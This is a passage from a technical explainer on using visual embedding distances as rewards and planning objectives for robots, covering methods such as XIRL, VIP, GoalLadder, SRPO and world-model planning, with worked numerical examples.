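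The method then returns to $V$ by computing the same kind of weights, $\beta_k$, between $\tilde{u}$ and each frame of $V$, and taking the weighted average frame number $\mu = \sum_k \beta_k k$. The loss is $(\mu - t)^2$, so starting at frame 30 and returning to frame 33 gives a loss of 9.

An encoder can't get a low loss by giving every frame the same embedding. All the weights would then be equal, and every trip would come back to the middle of the video. In a video of 60 frames, a trip that started at frame 5 would have a loss of about 650. To keep the loss low, the embeddings have to contain something that both videos share and that changes in the same order in each, such as how far the drawer is open. The shape of the hand doesn't help to find a matching frame in the gripper's video. Frames therefore end up close together when they show the same stage of the task, whether a hand or a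 gripper is doing it.

A video of another body can then serve as a goal. Zakka and colleagues take the last frame of each of the $N$ training videos and average the embeddings:

$$g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\text{last frame of video } i).$$

The agent's reward is the negative squared distance from its current embedding to $g$, divided by a constant to keep it in a convenient range. Because $g$ is the average of the last-frame embeddings, it doesn't correspond to any single picture. The drawer is open in every last frame, so the average keeps that feature, while differences in arm position or hand shape partly cancel out. This eases the problem of a goal photograph that specifies too much. However, the encoder works for only one task. Someone who wants the robot to fold a towel instead has to collect many towel-folding videos and train again, rather than just give the robot one new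 picture.

Zakka and colleagues tested XIRL in a flat simulated world where an agent sweeps three objects into a marked zone. The agent was either a stick, in one of three lengths, or a round body with two gripping arms. The long stick could sweep all three objects at once, while the gripper often moved them one at a time and took more than twice as long on average. The dataset had 1,000 demonstrations for each of the four bodies. The researchers trained an encoder on videos of three bodies, used it to reward an agent with the fourth, and repeated this with each body held out in turn. XIRL's reward carried over to the new body considerably better than three other learned rewards, including a time-contrastive one. The policies took exact positions as input, so only the reward came from images.

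In another test, Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on real videos of people pushing an object, then used its reward to train a simulated robot arm to do the same. The arm needed less practice than with a plain success-or-failure reward or with an earlier method that required people to pair human and robot frames by hand. They did not train a policy on a real robot.

They also plotted the reward for a simulated arm that ran into a drawer instead of opening it. The success-or-failure reward stayed at zero, while XIRL's reward rose as the arm moved towards the drawer. They count this as an advantage, because partial reward helps an agent early in training find the drawer. It also means an arm can collect some reward without opening the drawer.

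### Where the transfer fails

XIRL works across different bodies but performs poorly when visual appearance changes. In *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) made a version of the same sweeping task with varied visual appearance. With an encoder trained on the original version, the gripper succeeded in 35% of episodes in the varied version, and the long stick in 56%.

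They then filmed people reaching for a marker and putting a peg in a box, and took existing videos of people pushing objects. The objects, backgrounds and goal markers looked very different from the robot's surroundings. In simulation, a robot arm trained with XIRL's reward reached its target in 48% of episodes and pushed a cube to its goal in 19%. Time-contrastive training did worse, with 16% on reaching. The learned rewards were low even in successful episodes, because the finished scene looked so unlike the videos that its embedding was still far from the goal vector.

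Kumar and colleagues' own method, GraphIRL, keeps the cycle-consistency loss and changes what goes into the encoder. An object detector draws a box around the hand and each object in the video. The encoder receives only the corners of the boxes and the distances between their centres, and a network that models pairs of objects turns them into an embedding. Colours and textures never reach it. With this input, the success rates in simulation rose to 100% for reaching and 83% for pushing. The researchers then moved the trained policies to a real arm and ran 15 trials of each:

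| Task on the real arm | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a marker | 26% | 93% | 86% |
| Push a cube to a goal | 27% | 47% | 60% |
| Put a peg in a box | 6% | 60% | 53% |

GraphIRL did about as well as the hand-written reward, and better on pushing. But its inputs, box corners and distances between objects, are engineered state features. During the robot's training, Kumar and colleagues computed the boxes from object positions in the simulator's privileged state instead of using the detector. So the experiment shows that alignment can transfer a task from human hands to a robot arm if someone has already reduced the scene to object positions. The experiment didn't test whether an encoder can learn that reduction from a few hundred videos, and XIRL's results suggest that it can't.

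### Distance as the number of steps left

The next step was to train a single encoder for many tasks. Ma and colleagues did this with value-implicit pre-training (VIP), using about 72,000 clips from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. They treated every clip as a successful attempt to reach its own last frame. In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, the value is minus the (discounted) number of steps left. VIP sets this value equal to minus the latent distance, so a rule for learning values can be used to train the encoder.

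Write $d_k$ for the distance between frame $k$ of a clip and its last frame. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \gamma)\,\text{mean}(d_0) + \log \text{mean}\left(e^{\,1 + \gamma d_{k+1} - d_k}\right).$$

(In their main text, Ma and colleagues give the two distances in the exponent the opposite signs, but their derivation and code use this form.) The first term pulls the beginning of the clip towards its end, which stops the distances from growing without limit. The second term is small when every frame is about one step further from the goal than the frame after it. If $d_k = 1 + \gamma d_{k+1}$ held exactly, with the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.98, a frame one step before the end would be at distance 1, one ten steps before it at 9.1, and one fifty steps before it at 31.8. So two frames are near when a person would get from one to the other in a few frames of video, though distance grows more slowly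 as the gap widens. The distance is also the same in both directions, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes every action is as easy to undo as to do.

VIP's closest comparison was R3M, another 2022 encoder trained on the same clips. R3M combines a time-contrastive loss with a term that matches clips to written descriptions. The VIP group later produced LIV, which applies VIP's loss to both goal frames and written goals and adds a term for matching images to text.

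In one of two checks on VIP's distance, Ma and colleagues compared it with a human-written reward on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each filmed by three cameras. The human-written reward used exact values from the simulator, combining errors in the object's and robot's positions with bonuses for getting close. VIP's reward for a step was the drop in latent distance. For 8 of the 12 tasks, the two rewards correlated strongly from at least one camera, with $R^2$ as high as 0.95. Requiring only one camera is generous, because the same task could correlate well from one side of the stove and poorly from another, and a user with a single camera would not know which view they had. The human-written reward also depends on the robot's pose, so the reward from an encoder that mostly tracked the arm could still correlate quite well with it.

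The other check counted bumps, the steps in a successful demonstration where the distance to the last frame rises when it should fall. On 50-frame demonstrations by a real robot, 24% of steps were bumps for VIP, 32% for R3M, 37% for a network trained to classify photographs and 44% for CLIP. VIP had the fewest bumps even though it had trained on people and not robots.

The differences also affected control. A search program tried movements in the simulator and picked those that brought the frame closest to the goal frame. It solved about 30% of the kitchen tasks with VIP, and 44% when it could try more movements. With the other encoders, more search often made the results worse, because the program found situations that scored well without any progress on the task.

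On a real arm, Ma and colleagues trained policies to imitate around 20 demonstrations per task, then trained them again with more weight on the steps where the latent distance fell most. The added weight raised VIP's success rate from 50% to 100% for closing a drawer, where most of the recordings were failed attempts, and from 20% to 90% for folding a towel. R3M also improved on the drawer, from 10% to 80%, but never folded the towel. Each figure comes from only 10 trials.

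R3M and VIP embeddings were about equally useful as descriptions of the scene. When policies took them as input and imitated demonstrations, R3M reached 55.9% success and VIP 53.6%. The two differed mainly in whether their distances tracked progress. Part of VIP's advantage came from the pull between first and last frames. Ma and colleagues also trained an encoder to satisfy the one-step rule without that pull. It did better than the older encoders when the gripper started near the object, but was much less effective than VIP when the gripper started far away.

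### General-purpose encoders

Most widely used encoders had nothing to do with robots when they were trained. CLIP learns from pictures and their captions. For a batch of $B$ pairs, with image embeddings $z$ and caption embeddings $v$, one half of its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b} \log \frac{e^{S(z_b, v_b)}}{\sum_{j} e^{S(z_b, v_j)}},$$

and the other half swaps the roles of images and captions. Two pictures end up close when similar captions would fit them. A caption for the desk photograph might mention a desk, a mug and a lamp, and would probably be the same with the drawer open by 12 centimetres or 20. This fits CLIP's result in the bump count, where it did worst.

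DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, uses no captions. Its training program gives different crops of one photograph to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Each outputs a set of probabilities, and the loss is $-\sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}} \log p_i^{\text{student}}$, which is lowest when the student's output matches the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. A related loss does the same for individual patches hidden from the student. Crops of the same picture end up close together, as do pictures that share content and layout, and patch embeddings tend to match between similar parts of different objects. Ma and colleagues ran their tests before DINOv2 came out, but they included MoCo, an older encoder that also learns by matching crops of the same photograph. Neither encoder's objective involves time. MoCo's proportion of bumps was 38%, between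 those of R3M and CLIP.

V-JEPA 2 trains on video, but its loss doesn't compare early and late frames either. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut a clip into small blocks, each two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and remove some of them. An encoder $E$ processes what remains, $x$, and a predictor $P$ has to produce the embeddings of the missing blocks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \text{sg}\left(\bar{E}(y)\right) \right\rVert_1.$$

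Here $y$ is the complete clip, $\Delta$ marks where the missing blocks were, and $\bar{E}$ is a slow-moving average of the encoder. sg means that training doesn't adjust $\bar{E}$ to make the predictions easier. Without these precautions, the encoder could reach zero loss by giving every block the same embedding.

A variational autoencoder is trained to rebuild pixels, so it is penalized for every leaf on a tree that it draws in the wrong place. V-JEPA 2 is trained to predict embeddings, which can leave out such details if nothing in the rest of the clip would predict them, and keep things like the path of a moving object. Blocks end up close when they play a similar part in what the predictor has to fill in. This is a much vaguer kind of nearness than "a few steps apart", and the paper does not claim that the distance tracks progress on a task.

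Assran and colleagues trained the encoder on 22 million samples, including more than a million hours of video. They also used still images, each repeated to make a 16-frame clip, so the encoder has some experience of inputs like a single goal frame. To test the encoder, they froze it and trained a small network on top to recognise actions. On Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects, this network labelled 77.3% of clips correctly. This shows that the embeddings contain detailed information about motion. As with a linear probe, though, a good score doesn't mean that a plain distance between embeddings reflects this information. Assran and colleagues still used this distance to plan a robot's movements towards goal images, with some success.

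### The same data for every loss

It is hard to tell from these studies which objective is best, because the encoders also differ in their data and networks. In December 2025, Roy and colleagues removed those differences by starting every run from SigLIP 2, a recent relative of CLIP, and changing only the loss. They trained it further on 132 expert demonstrations from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The goals were written instructions rather than frames, so they adapted each loss to compare frames with a sentence.

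They also added a very simple loss as a baseline. Take an instruction $v$, an earlier frame $x_i$ and a later frame $x_j$ from the same demonstration. The *triplet loss* is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\; S(v, x_i) - S(v, x_j) + \alpha\right).$$

The loss drops to zero once the later frame is more similar to the instruction than the earlier one by a margin $\alpha$. It depends only on the order of the two frames, not on how many steps separate them.

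Roy and colleagues ran two tests on three tasks absent from the training data: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door. The first used pairs of moments from random and clumsy attempts, and measured how often the encoder gave a higher score to the moment with the higher true reward. Guessing would be right half the time. The second measured how consistently the encoder's score rose over time in expert demonstrations, on a scale where 100 means a perfect rise and 0 means no relation between score and time.

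| Training loss | Pairs in the right order | Rise during expert demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet | 68.9% | 62.6 |
| R3M (time-contrastive, images and text) | 66.4% | 61.4 |
| Time-contrastive, text only | 65.9% | 60.4 |
| VIP, text only | 58.1% | 32.4 |
| VIP, images and text | 56.1% | 28.5 |
| LIV | 52.1% | 34.0 |
| None (SigLIP 2 as released) | 46.9% | −18.5 |

This reverses the order that Ma and colleagues found. The plain ranking losses did best, and LIV, the most elaborate method, was barely better than guessing. Roy and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress in this field may have come from better data and larger networks rather than better objectives. The last row is also evidence against using a general image-and-text encoder without further training, at least for judging progress on a robot's task.

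But the comparison isn't quite fair to VIP. Its strong results came from 72,000 clips, whereas Roy and colleagues used 132 demonstrations. When Ma and colleagues trained VIP from scratch on only the 20 or so demonstrations of a real task, the resulting policies never succeeded, and the robot's safety system usually had to stop them. VIP's loss trains the encoder to produce distances of a particular size, while a ranking loss only trains it to get the order right, so VIP plausibly needs far more examples. With a small set of demonstrations, a ranking loss is the safer choice. The comparison doesn't show which objective would work better on millions of clips, or with goal frames in place of sentences.

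Camera position mattered here too, even though every encoder had trained on three views. With VIP's loss for images and text, the score for pressing a button rose over the course of expert demonstrations filmed by two of the cameras (57 and 64) but fell in those filmed by the third (−21). With the triplet loss, the score rose for all three cameras (between 82 and 95).

The results for opening a drawer show a weakness in tests that use only successful demonstrations. Averaged over the three cameras, LIV got 80 out of 100 on the test of whether its score rises during expert runs. On pairs of moments from clumsy attempts, its score was right 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A robot that is still learning spends nearly all its time in situations like those in the clumsy attempts. Ma and colleagues' bump count has the same limitation, since every robot demonstration in it reached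 the goal. For opening a door, none of the losses produced a score that reliably rose during expert runs, and their averaged results on that test ranged from −31 to 14.

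## Turning similarity to a goal frame into a reward

An agent that learns by trial and error needs a number after every step. With a trained encoder and a goal frame, a short program can supply one:

1. Before the attempt, encode the goal frame and divide the embedding by its own length. The result, $g$, has length 1.
2. At each step, encode the camera's current frame in the same way to get $z_t$.
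3. Compare $z_t$ with $g$.
4. Scale the result to a convenient range.
5. Pay the agent that amount.

The usual comparisons are Euclidean distance, $d(z, g) = \sqrt{\sum_i (z_i - g_i)^2}$, and the cosine similarity defined earlier. For vectors of length 1, each determines the other:

$$\lVert z - g \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 + \lVert g \rVert^2 - 2 z^\top g = 2 - 2\cos(z, g).$$

In an embedding of only three numbers, the photograph of the open drawer might give $g = (1, 0, 0)$ and the current frame $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, which already has length 1. The cosine is 0.8 and the distance is $\sqrt{2 - 1.6} = 0.632$. If the cosine was 0.6 one step earlier, the distance was $\sqrt{2 - 1.2} = 0.894$, so the last movement reduced the distance by 0.262.

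Both comparisons put frames in the same order, but a cosine reward changes less near the goal. Going from a cosine of 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.01 to the reward, while the distance falls from 0.141 to 0, so an agent rewarded by cosine has little incentive to close the final gap. Without the division in steps 1 and 2, the two comparisons can also order frames differently. The vector $(1.6, 1.2, 0)$ points in the same direction as $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, so its cosine with $g$ is still 0.8, but its distance from $g$ is 1.34.

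### Paying for closeness or paying for progress

Suppose the agent's reward at each step is the cosine similarity to the goal frame. An attempt ends after 50 steps or when the drawer reaches its target, and reaching the target adds a single reward of 1. An agent that holds the drawer just short of the target, where the similarity is 0.8, receives 40 in total. An agent that finishes after 10 steps receives about 8 on the way and 1 at the end, so training will favour the first agent.

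The problem arises because the attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal. If every attempt instead runs for the full 50 steps and the reward at the goal is 1 per step, an agent that arrives after 10 steps earns about 48, slightly more than the 40 from hovering. Using the negative distance instead of the cosine also removes the incentive to hover, because the agent is then penalized for every step it spends away from the goal, and finishing stops the penalties. But anything else that ends the attempt stops them too. At 0.632 per step, staying put for 50 steps gives a total penalty of 31.6, while crashing into the safety stop after 5 steps gives only 3.2.

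Another option is to reward improvement in similarity. In the example, the agent would get 0.262 for its last movement and nothing for staying where it is. It must lose 0.262 if it moves back, or it can accumulate reward by going back and forth. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for progress towards a destination, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on each lap.

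Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each situation a score, the *potential*, and pay

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the intermediate scores cancel and the discounted total is

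$$\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

A loop therefore earns nothing extra, and the best policy for the original reward is still best. This method is called *potential-based shaping*. With the negative latent distance as the potential and $\gamma = 0.99$, the movement in the example earns $0.894 - 0.99 \times 0.632 = 0.268$. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, except for multiplying all rewards by a positive constant.

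The guarantee holds however poor the encoder is, since $\Phi$ can be any function. A bad latent distance can slow learning, but it can't make a wrong behaviour optimal. Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how good each action is, and the agent can later correct those estimates from experience.

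An agent can learn from experience to overrule the latent distance only if it also has a task reward. Ng and colleagues add shaping to a task reward that already defines success. If the latent distance is the only source of reward, the shaping formula leaves the agent nothing to learn in the long run. As an attempt gets longer, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero, so every policy earns the same total, which is 0.894 when starting from the earlier frame.

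In practice, researchers often drop the $\gamma$ from the formula and pay the plain fall in distance, as Ma and colleagues did with VIP. This does give the agent something to learn, but the difference from paying at every step is smaller than it seems. For an attempt that never ends,

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (d_t - d_{t+1}) = d_0 - (1 - \gamma) \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} d_t,$$

so an agent paid for the plain fall in distance has exactly the same preferences as one charged for its distance at every step. The protection against a misleading encoder is gone. To get it back, someone has to supply a separate test of success.

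### Setting a success threshold

The simplest test of success that needs no sensor is a threshold on the latent distance. To set it, someone takes frames with measured drawer openings and labels each one a success or a failure. Lowering the threshold rejects more failures but also misses more successes.

The numbers below are invented, for 100 frames of each kind. The last two columns show the share of rewards that would go to failed attempts, first when 1 attempt in 100 succeeds and then when half do.

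| Threshold | Successes that pass | Failures that pass | Payments to failures, 1 in 100 succeeding | Payments to failures, half succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 62 | 1 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.15 | 90 | 8 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.20 | 97 | 25 | 96% | 20% |

Nearly all attempts fail at the start of training, so with a threshold of 0.15, which looks reasonable on the labelled frames, the small share of failures that pass still outnumbers the real successes by about nine to one. It makes sense to start with a stricter threshold, even though it misses more than a third of the successes, because an agent learns much more easily from a reward that is sometimes missing than from one given mostly for failures.

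The distance threshold can only be so small. Photographs of the same finished desk, taken minutes apart, will have slightly different embeddings because of camera noise and changing light, and a threshold below those differences would reject the finished desk itself. Requiring several frames in a row to pass helps with brief accidental matches, but not with an arm that can stay in a wrong position that passes.

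The labelled frames should include near misses, such as a drawer open 17 centimetres with everything else in place, which are rare in expert demonstrations. The calibration also has to be repeated with new drawer measurements as the policy improves, because it reaches situations outside the labelled set, and whenever the encoder is retrained, because every distance changes. This brings back some of the engineering that the goal frame was supposed to save, but only for a sample of frames, not at every step.

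### Choosing the goal frame during training

*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) uses a written instruction, such as "open the green drawer", instead of a goal photograph. The agent's camera frames become candidate goals. A *vision-language model* (here Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash), which takes images and text as input and produces text, compares two frames at a time and picks the one closer to what the user asked for.

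Its answers are often wrong, so Zakharov and Whiteson keep up to ten candidate frames and rate them with the Elo system from chess, in which a frame gains more points for beating a highly rated frame than a low-rated one. A single mistake changes a rating only slightly, and later comparisons can correct it. Every 5,000 steps, the top-rated frame becomes the goal. At first this might be a frame with the gripper near the handle, and later one with the drawer open.

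The reward is the negative Euclidean distance between 16-dimensional embeddings from a variational autoencoder, which keeps training on the agent's frames. If rewards were computed with the latest encoder, the reward for the same situation would keep changing. Zakharov and Whiteson therefore compute rewards with a frozen copy of the encoder. They replace the copy only when they update the goal, and then recompute the rewards for all stored experience.

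They then rescale the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and raise it to the power 20, which makes hovering near the goal much less rewarding. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.012, so 50 steps at that level earn 0.58, less than one step at the goal. This effect weakens closer to the goal, where a score of 0.95 becomes 0.36 and 50 steps earn about 18. The steep curve also gives an agent far from its goal almost no signal. Moving the goal up in stages probably makes up for this, because the current goal is rarely far beyond what the agent has already done.

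Zakharov and Whiteson tested GoalLadder on two classic control problems and five simulated robot-arm tasks, with three training runs each. Its average success rate was about 95%, compared with about 45% for the next best method, RL-VLM-F. RL-VLM-F queries the same vision-language model equally often with the same kind of question, but uses the answers to train a network that predicts rewards. That network has to learn from a few thousand labels, some of them wrong, whereas GoalLadder's autoencoder learns from every frame without labels. On the robot tasks, GoalLadder needed about 4,500 queries. PEBBLE, which learns a reward from comparisons that are always correct, needed about 15,000 comparisons to do as well.

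A third competing method used the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the frame and the instruction as its reward, and it failed on almost every task. So GoalLadder's success doesn't extend to latent distances in general. GoalLadder's encoder was trained only on this one simulated scene, in which little moves except the robot and the object it handles. Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that visual similarity may be a poor measure of progress in other settings.

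GoalLadder nearly matched the overall performance of an agent trained on the simulator's own hand-written reward. It beat that agent at opening the drawer, where the hand-written reward sometimes led the agent to learn to reach for the drawer but not to pull the handle.

### Checkpoints along a video

A video of the whole task shows an agent how to reach the goal, which a single goal frame does not. The simplest way to use the video is to cut it into a series of goal frames. Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018) for three Atari games in which points are so rare that an agent exploring at random hardly ever scores.

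"Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube" encoded one video of a person playing each game and placed a checkpoint every 16 frames. The agent earned 0.5 when the similarity between its own screen and a checkpoint passed a threshold. It had to reach the checkpoints in roughly the right order, and each gave a reward only once, so the agent gained nothing more by waiting beside one. The agents did better than human players on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, even when trained without the game's own score.

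Checkpoints suit such games well because a game character in a given room looks much the same whoever is playing. They are harder to use with the desk, where the demonstration shows a person's arm and the attempt shows a robot's. Each checkpoint also needs a similarity threshold. If the threshold is too strict, the agent may never collect the checkpoint and can get stuck there, unless the ordering rule lets it skip ahead.

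### Comparing two videos frame by frame

The alternative to checkpoints is to score a finished attempt as a whole. The attempt and the demonstration usually differ in length, so the program must first select which frames to compare.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, stretch the shorter sequence of embeddings by linear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring embeddings. They used this to train a video generator, not a robot policy. Given a first camera image and a destination, the generator produces a video of a robot going there, and the reward measures how well the video matches a recording of a real four-legged robot. The encoder is DINOv2 or CLIP, and the reward is

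$$R = 0.5\,R_{\cos} + 0.2\,R_{\text{temp}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{end}}.$$

$R_{\cos}$ is the average cosine over all pairs of frames, and $R_{\text{end}}$ is the average for the first and last pairs only. $R_{\text{temp}}$ compares the timing of changes. For each moment, Liu and colleagues compute the share of the total change in the embedding that has happened so far. Suppose the recording changes steadily, with shares of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while the generated video stands still at first, with 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. The average gap is 0.25, so $R_{\text{temp}}$ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Because this term depends only on the amount of change, a robot walking steadily in the wrong direction would still score 1, and the other two terms have to penalize that error.

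After this training, the path implied by the generated video was about half as far from the true path as it had been with the original generator. Liu and colleagues credit the embedding reward for the improvement.

Interpolation assumes that both videos keep roughly the same relative pace. If a robot spends the first half of its attempt finding the handle, the program compares those frames with a drawer that is already half open. *Optimal transport* drops the fixed pairing. It treats each video as a pile of frames and looks for the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other. With $T$ frames in the attempt and $M$ in the demonstration, it chooses amounts $P_{ij} \ge 0$ to minimise

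$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\left(1 - \cos(z_i, g_j)\right), \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}.$$

The reward for frame $i$ is then the negative of its share of the cost, $\sum_j P_{ij}(1 - \cos(z_i, g_j))$. The constraint on the right requires every frame of the demonstration to be matched, so an agent can't score well by staying close to a single one. If half of the demonstration shows the drawer open and the attempt never opens it, half of the total weight in $P$ must match open-drawer frames to closed-drawer frames, which adds to the cost.

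The formula does not depend on the order of the frames, though. If a demonstration of a drawer opening is played backwards, it has the same frames, so the transport cost between the two versions is zero. An agent that starts with the drawer open and closes it could therefore earn the same reward as one that opens it. Researchers who use optimal transport for tasks like this need either an encoder that captures the direction of motion or an extra term for frame order.

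Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid matching individual frames by encoding each video as one long vector. They take 16 evenly spaced frames from the agent's recent history and 16 from a goal video, and use the cosine similarity between the two vectors as a reward. A video generator makes the goal video from a picture and a description of the task. They compute the reward only every 128 steps of a 256-step attempt, so the agent receives it about twice per attempt.

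Compared with the environment's own detailed reward, the average score rose from 154 to 814 on a simulated task of placing an object on a shelf, and from 398 to 822 on picking an object out of a bin. These gains can't be attributed to the cosine alone, because Wang and colleagues added it to the environment's reward along with another learned term that estimates how likely an action is to lead to the goal image.

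### Distance to clusters of successful runs

A single demonstration shows one way of doing a task. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, compare failed attempts with the agent's own successes instead. The agent is a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It makes a batch of attempts in a simulator, and the simulator reports which succeeded. V-JEPA 2 then turns the video of each attempt into a single embedding. A clustering program groups the successful embeddings, so that putting the mug away first and putting the plate away first can form separate groups. For each failed attempt $i$, $d_i$ is the squared distance to the nearest group's centre, and the reward is

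$$R_i = 0.8 \times \text{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{d_i - \bar{d}}{\sigma_d}\right),$$

where $\bar{d}$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation over all failures, and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, but its text says that a smaller distance earns more.) A typical failure gets 0.4, and one that is a standard deviation closer to success gets 0.58.

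Successful attempts get a reward of 1, so no failure can outscore a success, however close it looks to the goal. The agent receives the reward once per attempt, so it can't build up a large total by hovering near the goal. Similarity here only ranks the failures, and the simulator's privileged state determines which attempts count as successes. The method needs at least one success before it can make comparisons.

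Fei and colleagues tried several weights in place of 0.8. Giving failures no reward worked worst, followed by weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. They also tried replacing the agent's own successes with 50 fixed expert runs per task. Training then took about 1.4 times as many steps and ended at a lower level of performance, presumably because the agent had found ways of doing the tasks that the experts hadn't used.

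The main test was LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The model succeeded 48.9% of the time after seeing one demonstration per task, and 99.2% after training with SRPO. Most of that gain doesn't depend on latent distance, since the best of the other models trained by reinforcement learning reached 98.0% with only success or failure as its reward, though it also had extra camera views and joint readings as input. SRPO's lead was larger on the group of long tasks, where it reached 98.6% against 94.0%.

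Fei and colleagues also compared three ways of measuring progress: raw pixels, the general-purpose encoder ImageBind, and V-JEPA 2, which SRPO uses. They used 700 successful and 300 failed attempts from simulation and real robots.

| Measure of progress | Rank correlation with time, successes | Steps on which progress rose | Gap between successes and failures, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
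| Pixels | 0.125 | 50% | 2.1 |
| ImageBind | 0.957 | 84% | 18.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.998 | 99% | 188.8 |

These figures overstate how well the encoders perform. For pixels, Fei and colleagues compared each single frame with the last frame. For ImageBind and V-JEPA 2, they compared a growing piece of the video with the whole video. A longer piece has more in common with the whole, so the distance tends to fall whether or not the encoder captures anything about the task. They also picked successful attempts that moved steadily towards the goal. The gap in the last column has a similar problem. They scored each success against its own complete video, which guarantees a top score at some point, but scored each failure against clusters from other attempts.

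The comparison between ImageBind and V-JEPA 2 is fairer, since both were given the same growing pieces. Training an agent on each measure is a better test still. The agent learned very slowly with pixels. With ImageBind, it learned faster at first and then levelled off at about 85% success, while with V-JEPA 2 it kept improving. This supports the claim that the encoder matters, at least when it embeds whole videos.

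On a real robot arm, Fei and colleagues rewarded improvement instead of closeness to the goal. They computed the progress score at every step of recorded attempts and gave more weight in training to the steps where it rose most. Across five tasks, including folding towels and wiping a whiteboard, they report average gains of 66.8% and 86.7% over plain imitation for two policy networks.

### Similarity against learned rewards

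None of these studies changed only the kind of reward and kept everything else the same. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer in *WorldArena 2.0*. They trained a robot policy inside seven world models, which generate the camera images that would follow the robot's actions. These models have no exact drawer position or bottle angle to read, so the reward has to come from the images.

They tried three rewards on two tasks, pressing a bell and righting a bottle:

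- a similarity reward, which compares the generated image with a picture of the finished task using LPIPS, a distance between the internal features of an image network
- a learned reward, from a network trained on 3,000 simulator runs
- a vision-language reward, from the model Qwen3.5-9B with no training on these tasks.

They then tested every policy in the ordinary simulator, which checked success from exact positions. The middle three rows below are averages over the seven world models, calculated from the individual results.

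| Training | Pressing the bell | Righting the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Vision-language reward | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| Similarity to a goal image | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Learned reward | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Simulator's own reward and physics | 87.3% | 78.9% |

Similarity to a single image did about as well as a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model, and only two or three percentage points worse than a reward network that needed thousands of simulator runs. That is a good result for someone who has a goal image but no labelled data. But differences this small could easily be due to chance, because Jin and colleagues did only one training run per combination. They also reported the best score each policy reached on the test episodes at any point in training, which inflates all the figures somewhat.

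The choice of world model mattered more than the choice of reward. With the similarity reward, success at pressing the bell ranged from 50.8% in the worst world model to 72.1% in the best. The large gap to the bottom row can't be attributed to the rewards alone, because the policies in that row also trained with the simulator's real physics instead of generated images.

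## Planning toward a goal frame with a world model

An agent that learns from a latent-distance reward needs many attempts before it acts well. A planner can use the same distance without learning a policy. Before the robot moves, the planner uses a world model to predict the embedding that would follow each candidate movement, then chooses a movement by comparing these predictions with the goal frame's embedding. The current frame's distance to the goal frame can't guide this choice because it is the same for every candidate.

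### The planning loop

Most planners of this kind follow the same steps:

1. Encode the camera's current frame and the goal frame with the same encoder.
2. Sample several hundred action sequences at random from a bell curve.
3. Roll each sequence forward in the world model. The current embedding and the first action give a predicted embedding, which goes back into the model with the second action, and so on to the end of the sequence.
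4. Score each sequence by the distance between its last predicted embedding and the goal embedding.
5. Keep the best-scoring sequences, fit a new bell curve to them and sample again. After a fixed number of rounds, take the centre of the curve as the plan.
6. Execute the first action, or the first few, then take a new frame and start again.

Step 5 is the cross-entropy method, which doesn't need a formula for how the score depends on the action. Suppose a plan for the desk is a single number, how far to pull the drawer, and the goal frame shows the drawer open by 20 centimetres. The first five samples are −9, −2, 5, 11 and 16. If the latent distance works well here, 11 and 16 score best, so the new curve is centred at 13.5 with a spread of 2.5. The next samples are 10, 12, 14, 16 and 19, and the best two move the centre to 17.5. A third round might move it to about 19.8.

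Replanning (step 6) matters because the model's predictions drift from what actually happens. In *DINO-WM* (2024), Zhou, Pan and colleagues compared a planner that executed its whole plan at once with one that kept replanning. Replanning raised success from 80% to 98% in a simulated maze and from 74% to 96% in a task where the agent must pass through a door in a wall. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, success rose only from 86% to 90%.

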